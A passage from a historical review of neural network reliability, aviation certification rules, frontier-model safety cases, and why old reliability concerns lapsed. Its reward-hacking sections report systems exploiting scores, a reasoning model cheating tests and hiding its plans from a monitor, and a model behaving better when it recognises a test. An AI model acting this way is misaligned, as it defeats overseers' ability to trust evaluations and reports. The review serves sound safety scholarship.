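|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1 in 10,000 |
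| 1 in 1,000 | One in ten | About 1 in 1,100 |

If the operator checks less carefully, advice that is ten times better makes the plant only about 10% safer, and a safety case that assumed full checking would understate the risk by a factor of nine. The operator's behaviour is reasonable, because at 20 recommendations a day the better adviser makes a mistake about once in 50 working days, and the checks in between find nothing.

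These figures are invented, and how much people relax will vary from job to job. An assessor can measure this, for example by slipping known errors into the advice and counting how many people notice, much as airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of luggage. The assessor should also ask whether the person has any way to check the advice, as the cytologists who used Papnet in Sydney had.

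In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned that operators may trust a system too much or too little and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

Regulators still accept a lower assurance level when a network only advises. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Bezzecchi and colleagues report (Cofer works for Collins) that the company deliberately chose a function that falls under level D because the pilot makes the decision. The FAA agreed with Collins on the evidence it would need, including test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data. The low level seems fair here,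 since a poor recommendation would mostly waste fuel, even if the pilot never questioned it.

FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition, is a harder case. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes it as helping crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions, but in an emergency a crew may have little time to think of an option the software left out.

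### Aviation rules in late 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for trained networks. A joint committee of SAE International (an American standards body) and EUROCAE has been working on one, called ARP6983 or ED-324, since 2019. The committee's secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who in 2001 worked out how to verify a neural fuel gauge. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

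The draft keeps the structure of the older standards and adds a stage for the network. Developers write requirements for the trained part, manage the data, train and verify the model, and show that it performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training. After that, the ordinary software and hardware standards apply. Like the earlier Aston guidelines, the draft treats data as something to specify, control and verify. The presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, which is close to Nabney and colleagues' position.

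The committee has limited the first issue to networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to level C. This excludes functions whose failure might be hazardous or catastrophic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say there is no agreement yet on guidance for those levels. The argument that Kurd and Kelly found missing is therefore still unavailable for the functions where they most wanted it. The draft also leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report, so it will not settle whether pilots keep checking advice.

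EASA and the FAA both take part in this work but tend to favour different grounds for acceptance. EASA has tried to settle the general framework first. It uses the term "learning assurance" for planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the result generalises well enough. This extends the old reliance on a sound process from writing code to training. EASA also expects developers to quantify how far performance could fall on new data.

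The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects, beginning with low-risk ones. It worries that the draft standard puts too much weight on how people develop a network and too little on the network they end up with. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the model:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- its behaviour both inside and outside its intended operating conditions;
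- its expected error in use;
- the confidence that its outputs deserve;
- how much an output changes when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

Most of this would have been familiar to engineers in the 1990s. Zakrzewski's bound on how fast an output can change is a strict answer to the question about sensitivity, and Bishop's density check tests whether the data cover an input. The FAA seems right to emphasize coverage, since Questar shows that a project with a sound method can still produce a network that gives wrong outputs on unfamiliar data. But data that cover all the valid inputs could still be wrong if they came from the plant with the faulty gauge.

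The two authorities agree more closely about learning in service. The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" ones, much as NASA's 2002 guide did. An updated version of a learned system needs fresh assurance before release. A learning system changes too often for that, so the roadmap suggests that it may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. AIA, a trade association of American aerospace companies, considers current certification largely suitable for learned systems. The FAA agrees as far as its general regulations are concerned, which require equipment to do its job without unacceptable hazards. But it considers its detailed software guidance inadequate for learned systems.

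European rules are moving ahead of the standard meant to support them. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first regulations for AI that assists people or works with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they also cover systems trained without labelled examples, which the first issue of the standard will not. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on what it calls advanced automation. In advanced automation the person may be at a distance or absent, so an applicant cannot rely on the system having only an advisory role. By September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses to the public comments on the first proposal, and a second proposal was to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

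### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers and researchers working on the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have taken more from the safety case than from the software standards. A safety case does not need a link from every requirement to a weight. It needs an argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that a developer could make into four kinds:

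- Inability: the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Control: the model might be capable, but safeguards around it would prevent one.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but would behave well.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

Control arguments extend Kurd and Kelly's idea of monitoring a network's outputs. They also share the reactor alarm's problem with context, because the same code may be harmless in one setting and an attack in another. Trustworthiness is close to the goal of having a network compute the intended function, and it is no easier to establish for a model with billions of weights. Inability had little place in the older work because nobody feared that a heart-attack network might have other capabilities. Under deference, the AI advises the assessors themselves, who may then also stop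 checking.

Aviation assessors begin with a system's intended function and operating conditions, and EASA suggests asking the applicant what the system should *not* be used for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't answer these questions briefly. The developer can write a safety case about one danger, such as help with cyberattacks, but has to guess which dangers to cover.

The older tradition also shows how a safety case can go wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had harmed its preparation. Its writers had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. An independent assessor with time and access is the obvious protection against this. But American and European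 law does not require a developer to obtain a certificate before releasing a frontier model, so the company that writes the safety case usually also decides whether to accept it.

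## The wrong objective, and systems that act on their own account

A safety case is an argument that a system meets its stated objective, but the objective itself can be wrong. If a reactor's owners reward a learning controller for every hour without an alarm, it may learn to run the reactor almost cold, which sets off no alarms but makes hardly any product. The controller has learned exactly what its owners rewarded, so this error comes from the reward, unlike the asthma pattern, which came from the data.

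Most networks in the reliability literature learned from examples with known right answers, so this problem had fewer ways to arise. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The developer scores the results and leaves the method to the program, so a carelessly chosen score can favour a method nobody wanted.

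### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A beginner is very unlikely to reach a distant goal by accident, so the program needed rewards along the way. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". On each circle, it earned a reward while riding towards the goal and received no penalty while riding away. Riding a bicycle in circles of a suitable size is also physically stable.

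Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move from one position to the next toward the goal. The table gives the totals for a bicycle that starts at the first position, with and without a matching 3-point penalty for moving back.

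| Route | Original reward | 3 points added for moving forward | 3 added forward, 3 subtracted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One trip forward and back, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 trips forward and back, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the bonus alone, a trip forward and back gains 2 points and loses 1, so the bicycle scores higher the longer it delays arriving. Adding the matching penalty makes the same trip lose 2 points, as it did originally, so the direct route is best again.

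### Which added rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general condition. The designer gives every state *s*, such as a position on the road, a number Φ(*s*) called its potential. The reward added for moving from *s* to *s*′ must then be

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If the added reward has this form, the best behaviour with it is also the best behaviour without it, and the reverse.

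In Klassen's example there is no discounting, so *γ* = 1. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A move forward therefore adds 3, a move back subtracts 3, and the last move adds nothing. Every route from the first position to the goal gains 9 points in total, as the table shows, so the ranking of the routes cannot change.

The same cancellation works in general. Over a run of *T* steps, the added rewards come to

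Σ *γ*ᵗ [*γ*Φ(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>t</sub>)] = *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>),

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting state is the same whatever the program does. With discounting, the term for the final state shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Without it, the theorem requires every run to end in the same final state.

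The factor *γ* in the formula makes the rewards for a round trip cancel. Suppose *γ* = 0.9 and the bicycle moves from a potential of 0 to one of 3 and back. The formula adds 2.7 for the first move and subtracts 3 for the second. The second move comes a step later, so its 3 is discounted to 2.7, and the two cancel. If the designer instead added 3 and subtracted 3, each round trip would give a net gain of 0.3, before any penalty for moving.

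Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse behaviour earn the most reward. The ideal potential of a state is the most reward the program could still collect from it, and they showed that a rough estimate also helps. In one of their test grids, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, and each step cost 1 point. They estimated a square's potential by dividing its distance to the goal by 0.8 and making the result negative, so a square 18 steps away had a potential of −22.5.

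The theorem let designers rule out a known type of mistake in advance, rather than just fix it in the bicycle example. But it protects only the original reward. If that reward counts reaching the goal and ignores pedestrians, the best policy may be to ride through them, and potential-based bonuses will not change that.

### Creatures that fell over

Researchers who evolved their controllers ran into the same problem. An evolutionary algorithm starts with many random designs, then repeatedly scores them, keeps the best, and copies those with small random changes. In 1994 Karl Sims used one to design simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small networks of simple units driving their joints.

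Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Sims wanted creatures that could walk and scored them by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures scored well by falling over. When a tower 10 metres high topples without slipping, its middle moves 5 metres sideways, so it averages half a metre per second without muscles. Sims then let each creature collapse before scoring began. In water, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator calculated motion step by step with a simple method that accumulated errors when parts moved fast, and these errors propelled the creatures at impossible speeds.

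Correcting a score can open another loophole. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some grew into towers instead. Krcah changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

Two cases from 1997 were closer to engineering practice. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and quickly got nearly perfect scores. The software produced forces too large for the simulator to store, and the simulator recorded some of them as zero, which counted as an extremely gentle landing. In a student contest at the University of Texas, an evolved neural network played a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. It won many games by choosing squares so far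 away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed.

Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. Yet researchers mostly treated each case as an obstacle, fixed it and told the story at conferences. Sims, too, regarded the creatures' discoveries as an amusing but impractical way to debug a simulator. Ng and colleagues called the reward failures "bugs", though in quotation marks.

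Treating these failures as design errors was reasonable at the time, because they happened in simulation, anyone watching could see them, and the repairs usually worked. On that view, the work is over once the creature walks. But if the problem is a general hazard, a more powerful search may still find a loophole in the repaired score, so developers need some protection that does not depend on having foreseen every loophole.

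### Wiener's warning of 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had described the general hazard long before. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) describes a hypothetical learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the country. In a smaller example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy.

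Wiener also worried that a machine might finish acting before people understood what it was doing and knew to switch it off. He therefore argued that people should check beforehand that the goal they gave a machine was "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program at IBM that was one of Wiener's main examples, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of the reply: "A machine is not a genie". Samuel held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them. Samuel was right that the machine had no will, but Wiener's bottle factory example doesn't depend on the machine having one. The trouble comes from the subsidiary intentions. For example, falling over follows logically from a score for speed, but Sims had not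 intended it.

There is little sign that neural network engineers used Wiener's warning. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, places Wiener's essay in a broad public argument about automation, alongside the work of social critics and films about computers out of control. The engineers who assessed networks thirty years later took their ideas mainly from software standards and safety cases. The assessors of the Aston car-engine project came close to Wiener's point when they complained that nobody had ranked its conflicting objectives, but they treated this as a gap in the project's paperwork. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, expresses surprise at how strongly the essay overlaps with the forum's own discussions of AI risk, which suggests that this later group had not got its ideas from Wiener either.

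### Behaving differently when tested

Researchers working on reliability seem never to have asked whether a network might behave one way when assessed and another in use, model the people overseeing it, or deceive them. This is hard to prove, but Kurd and Kelly set out what a safety argument should cover, and none of their four safety goals addresses these possibilities. The statistical arguments also depended on the assumption that a network handles a test case like any other case.

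This assumption was sound for the networks of the time. A fixed multilayer perceptron has no memory, so it gives the same output for the same input whether or not it is being tested. It could treat a test differently only if the inputs revealed that it was a test, and the pneumonia network received 46 facts about a patient, none of them about who was using the network. Paven limited his validation guidance to multilayer perceptrons and radial basis function networks, in which each unit responds to inputs near its own centre, because he thought a framework for every kind of network might miss mistakes specific to one kind. He therefore left out recurrent networks, which feed some of their values back in and can carry information from one case to the next.

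Deception needs more than memory. A system that deceives has to represent what somebody else believes, and its training has to favour misleading that person. Training a network on known right answers does not reward misleading ones. The engineers did not discuss deception, and nothing shows that they considered the possibility and rejected it, although that would have been a fair judgement about small networks.

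An experiment in evolutionary computation also shows that systems far too simple to deceive can behave differently when tested. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

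The copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test, and they had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent during normal running and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

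The experiment needed only a test that removed a useful behaviour, some difference between the test and normal running, and a great many variants to select from. The programs had no beliefs about Ofria. Network engineers also tested their systems, but they typically chose among a handful of trained networks, while an evolutionary run could go through tens of thousands of designs. The engineers' guidelines did not list "the system cannot tell that this is a test" among the assumptions that assessors should check. With so few networks to choose from, this omission probably did little harm at the time, but it did harm later.

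### Reward hacking and test awareness in language models

By 2016, AI developers were describing wrong objectives as a general weakness of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports on a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets but none for finishing. Like the bicycle, the boat went in circles, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly crashed and caught fire but still scored about 20% higher than human players.

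Researchers now call this reward hacking, and it has become a practical problem in training language models to write software. Automatic tests usually provide the reward, and a program can pass a test without doing the job. Lehman and colleagues describe an early case in GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs. When used to fix a sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the right answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to it and every competing program.

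Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported similar behaviour in a much more capable system in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training, one model learned to make programs quit before the tests had run, in a way that counted as success. The reasoning it wrote out before acting often included explicit plans to cheat, and a second model that read this reasoning detected much of the cheating. When the researchers also penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually stopped writing out such plans but continued to cheat. As with Ofria's second test, the penalty selected for behaviour that the monitoring could not detect.

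Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report released with the model, says that in some safety tests the model remarked that the situation looked like a test. When researchers weakened the internal features associated with recognising artificial situations, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. At least part of its good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them. Language models usually have fixed weights too, but their inputs can run to many pages, and an invented company with an unlocked database is a much stronger sign of a test than anything in a patient's 46 measurements.

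## Why some concerns lasted and others lapsed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, proposed five research problems, including reward hacking. The paper became a starting point for much later work. It cites 170 sources, but the earlier work on reward hacking that it leaves out includes the 1998 paper on the bicycle that rode in circles and the 1999 theorem on added rewards.

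Several other concerns came back in the same way, while some had never gone away and a couple largely faded.

| Concern | What happened after about 2000 |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Continued, mainly among users of Bayesian and other statistical methods |
| Certification | Continued in aviation and among safety engineers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Continued in engineering as novelty detection, then returned for deep networks as out-of-distribution detection |
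| Comprehensibility | Returned as explainable AI and interpretability |
| Proof | Returned as neural network verification |
| Wrong patterns | Returned as shortcut learning |
| Wrong objectives | Returned as reward hacking |
| Tolerance of damage | Faded in the mid-1990s, then returned with hardware faults in the training of large models |
| Learning in flight | Faded, apart from simpler adaptive controllers |

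### Who cited the older work

Reference lists are a rough test of whether researchers continued a line of work or started it again. Three papers from 2016 and 2017 each did much to establish a field. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that deep networks were overconfident, and *Reluplex* (2017) introduced the verifier of that name.

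| Paper | References | From before 2005 | Of these, on the reliability of neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 170 | 30 | None |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 41 | 11 | One, on confidence in speech recognition |
| Guo and colleagues | 50 | 11 | Two, by Denker and LeCun (1990) and MacKay (1992) |
| *Reluplex* | 34 | 5 | None |

In each of the four papers, 15% to 27% of the references are to old work, but most of that work comes from other fields. The older references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are largely to work in statistics, econometrics and reinforcement learning. Those in *Reluplex* are on linear programming, search algorithms and the visual cortex.

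Work on calibration has been the most continuous. Temperature scaling is a simplified form of a method that John Platt published in 1999 for support vector machines, which were then displacing neural networks. Guo and colleagues also cite the 2005 comparison by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. Caruana had earlier worked on the pneumonia study. They don't cite Richard and Lippmann's 1991 paper on what a classifier's outputs mean.

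The clearest break is in novelty detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel mainly tested a simple check, which flags an input if the network's highest class probability is low. They also added a second set of layers that reconstructs the input from the classifier's hidden units, and trained a further component to judge whether the input was normal. On speech with background noise or in another language, this raised the average chance of ranking a normal recording above an abnormal one from 80% to 97%. Pomerleau had made ALVINN reconstruct its camera image for the same purpose 24 years earlier. Hendrycks and Gimpel cite neither that work nor Bishop's density check, and they call the subject "underexplored".

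The earliest work *Reluplex* cites on verifying networks is a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, whose method could handle at most 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* does not cite Thrun's proofs from 1994 or Zakrzewski's from 2001.

A missing citation does not prove ignorance, because authors have limited space and tend to cite work they build on or compete with. Four papers are also a small sample. But Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, an early version of the paper on readable models discussed above, dated research on comprehensible models to the early 1990s at the latest and wrote that much of the new work on explanations came from people who knew very little about that research. Rudin belongs to the older field and has an interest in making it better known, but the four papers' reference lists support the complaint.

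### When networks went out of fashion

Timing is the best test of explanations for the break. Research on fault tolerance had mostly stopped by the mid-1990s, and interest in neural networks in general was falling by the end of that decade. Anything that began with deep learning in 2012 came too late to have caused either decline.

The obvious early reason some concerns lapsed is that researchers moved to other methods. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and publication counts, found that networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s, largely because they were hard to train. Backpropagation does not guarantee the best weights, so a developer might need several attempts and a lot of adjustment, and each attempt was slow on the computers of the time. Support vector machines were accurate and came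 with attractive mathematical guarantees. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, published by Understanding AI, gives a first-hand account of a 2008 Princeton course that left the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

Researchers who left neural networks often took their concerns with them, so the change of fashion weakened the concerns less than it weakened their connection to neural networks. Platt wanted probabilities from support vector machines, and Diederich extracted rules from these machines. Christopher Williams, who had studied Bayesian error bars for networks in 1995, went on to co-write the standard textbook on Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose error bars grow wider farther from the data.

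When neural networks became popular again, many of the people using them were new. The turning point was AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most machine learning researchers had not anticipated the shift that followed. In 2013, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a deep learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, where Hendrycks and Gimpel later presented their paper. Rudin noted that universities were now training researchers in deep learning but not in readable models.

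If this explanation is right, continuity should be strongest where some of the same people or applications remained. The calibration paper fits, because it cites LeCun and Caruana, who were both active throughout. The one relevant older reference in Hendrycks and Gimpel also fits, because some speech recognition systems of the 1990s combined neural networks with statistical models, and their designers needed to know how far to trust each part.

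### What benchmarks rewarded

A benchmark is a shared task with a fixed dataset and a score, so that researchers can compare their methods directly. Koch and Peterson trace the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had grown tired of paying for AI projects it could not evaluate. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings that were new to their programs, the most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

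The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, which surprised most people. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won decisively. One researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but the contest had settled a debate that had lasted years.

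Other fields took up the idea. David Aha, then a graduate student, created a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, researchers could then train on one part of a dataset and rank their methods by the results on the rest. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that benchmarks took over in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Before that, the field was small enough that everyone knew one another, and a demonstration impressed people if it did something no machine had done before. Some interviewees thought the field needed another way to track progress once it became much larger.

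Accuracy on a shared test set doesn't measure most of what reliability engineers cared about. As Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, researchers typically split one set of examples at random into training and test data. On such a test, a network scores better for learning the asthma pattern, faces few unfamiliar inputs and gets no credit for declining to answer.

Selecting for accuracy can make a network less reliable. Guo and colleagues found that during one late stage of training, a 110-layer image classifier's error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, while its probabilities became more overconfident. A developer who chose the version with the best benchmark score would have chosen the one with the worse probabilities.

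Koch and Peterson describe a similar narrowing. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit. Tables of accuracy later replaced most of these plots. After 2012, researchers found that larger networks with more data reliably scored higher, and the safest career choice was to improve slightly on the current best result. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the opacity of large networks made them harder to judge by anything except their scores.

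Koch and Peterson's argument explains the early years of deep learning well but the 1990s poorly. They write that peer review and theory preserved other values until about 2012. They did not study reliability research, so applying their argument to it is an inference.

Benchmarks also helped revive some of the old concerns. The *Unified Survey* notes that earlier attempts to detect anomalies with deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel reused public datasets and proposed standard scores, which gave other researchers a baseline to improve on. Calibration also has a standard score, and verification has an annual competition. Comprehensibility has been harder to measure, and Lipton found that papers used "interpretable" in several conflicting senses, often without defining it.

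When researchers turn a concern into a score, the score may measure something easier. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether a detector could tell handwritten digits from letters, photographs or random noise, whereas the doctors who used Questar needed to know whether an electrode had come loose. Still, a narrow test that hundreds of people work on may do more for a concern than a better question that nobody pursues. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the success of benchmarks in driving progress "undeniable" but the scientific case for them much less clear.

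### Cheap errors and cautious regulators

The main users of machine learning also changed. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011, and Facebook hired LeCun to start its own laboratory in 2013. By 2022, according to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

Under Chow's rule, if showing an irrelevant advertisement costs a company a tenth of a cent and having a person check it costs 25 cents, the company should never have a person check, however unsure the network is. The company can also try a new version of the network on live users and count the clicks. The designer of a brake controller cannot learn from failures in this way, and needs evidence that it is reliable before it is used.

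If reliability got little attention because errors did little harm, interest should have returned when people began to consider deep networks for more dangerous work. All four papers from 2016 and 2017 mention such work. Guo and colleagues begin with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, Hendrycks and Gimpel with diagnosis, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* refers to industrial processes and health systems. But researchers often open a paper with a dramatic application, and the calibration experiments used photographs of birds and cars, news articles, and film reviews. Only *Reluplex* tested networks meant for a safety-critical job, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, and its acknowledgments include a Federal Aviation Administration official who provided comments.

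By keeping networks in advisory roles, regulators protected the public from systems that nobody could assure, but they also left manufacturers with little reason to pay for better assurance. They might have rejected a network in a brake controller even if the argument for it was good. Learning in flight is the clearest case of a concern that depended on one institution. NASA had supplied the aircraft, the pilots and most of the questions, and when its researchers turned to simpler controllers, few others had a reason to study how to certify a network whose 23 weights changed in flight.

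Yet the same caution kept safety engineers concerned about the basic problem, because they still could not approve networks for the most demanding uses. In *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, Hessami and Sutherland (2019) told a symposium on safety-critical systems that people considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe in the current state of the art. Kurd and Kelly had complained of much the same gap 16 years earlier.

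### How much was due to size?

Another possible explanation is that the old methods stopped working because networks grew. LeCun's 1989 digit reader had about 10,000 weights and AlexNet had 60 million, although Koch and Peterson describe the two designs as nearly identical.

Some methods, such as translating each unit into a rule or testing a grid of inputs, became impractical as networks grew. Methods that need only a network's outputs, such as temperature scaling, have remained much more practical.

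Network size cannot have caused the decline of interest in reliability, because networks were still small at the time. Nor does it explain why later papers didn't cite earlier methods, since a method that no longer works can still be worth mentioning. People can also be too quick to judge a method infeasible. In June 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described formal verification as often not feasible for modern machine learning. Eight months later *Reluplex* reported proofs about the ACAS Xu networks, which were small by the standards of 2017 but meant for a real aircraft system.

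Concern about damage tolerance lapsed for a separate reason, the move away from purpose-built circuits. Koch and Peterson note that custom parallel chips proved too expensive. From 2007, Andrew Ng and students at Stanford showed that ordinary graphics chips could speed up training instead. Hardware faults became pressing again only when companies began training one model on thousands of chips for months, so that even rare faults could be expected during a run.

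The most likely sequence begins around 2000, when the change of fashion and weak demand from regulated industries separated reliability research from neural networks. The first deep learning researchers then had little reason to look for that research, because they worked with benchmarks and their errors had minor consequences. When they later took up the old concerns, the size of their networks determined which of the old methods they could use.

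### The case that little was lost

Someone who worked in one of these fields throughout might not have seen a decline. Bayesian models were among the most popular in machine learning in the 2000s. Hodge and Austin surveyed the literature on novelty detection in 2004, and engineers went on using it to monitor machinery. Pulina and Tacchella were verifying small networks two years before AlexNet. Researchers have built on the 2017 verifier ever since, most recently in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for image networks.

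The figures from Koch and Peterson partly support this objection. The two write that the rivals of deep learning "effectively faded away" after 2013, but their counts show that the number of papers on those methods held steady while the number on deep learning grew enormously. A steady flow of papers is enough to preserve knowledge of these methods, even as their share of the field shrinks.

The objection is convincing for research on confidence, where Guo and colleagues could draw on 25 years of earlier work. There was a break in research on proof, but it probably did little harm. *Reluplex* relies on automated reasoning techniques that were developed mainly after 2000, so researchers would not have learned them from Thrun.

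More seems to have been lost in novelty detection. Pomerleau had warned that checking for novelty by reconstructing the input might not work for large or broadly trained networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their version of this check on small networks trained only on digits or speech sounds, where this weakness was unlikely to appear. Knowing about the warning would not have solved the problem, but it might have led someone to test for it sooner.

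### AI safety and safety engineering

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does look for predecessors. It praises engineers who study computers that control physical machinery, and calls the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system "impressive and successful". But it adds that this community had not worked much on modern machine learning. It also credits what it calls the futurist community, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with studying the dangers of very advanced AI at a more philosophical level.

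An early call for AI safety work came in a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who wanted to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human. The paper mainly concerned planning programs, which reason with explicit rules. That same year, Thrun was proving that a neural network would not drive a robot arm into a table.

They may have missed this work because of how it was labelled. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières describe how researchers who favoured explicit rules long "mocked and ostracized" those who worked on neural networks. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adds that, until recently, people were more likely to call the revival of neural networks machine learning than AI. Someone looking for earlier work on AI safety would therefore find Weld and Etzioni more easily than a NASA report on flight control.

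AI safety research and safety engineering define the problem differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind and the system produces harmful and unexpected results. This definition focuses on the system's design and the designer's intentions. A safety engineer starts from the harm and looks for everything that could contribute to it, including maintenance, staff training and an operator who has stopped checking the system's advice. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe compared three of the 2016 problems with real cases to find what the framework had missed. They argued that it should also consider the people and organisations around a system.

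There are signs of closer contact between machine learning and safety engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, cites studies of aviation safety, hospital care and organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, alongside papers on machine learning. Safety cases are a more practical link, because a developer who writes one has to use the engineers' method as well as cite it. However, there is usually no outside authority that can refuse the result.
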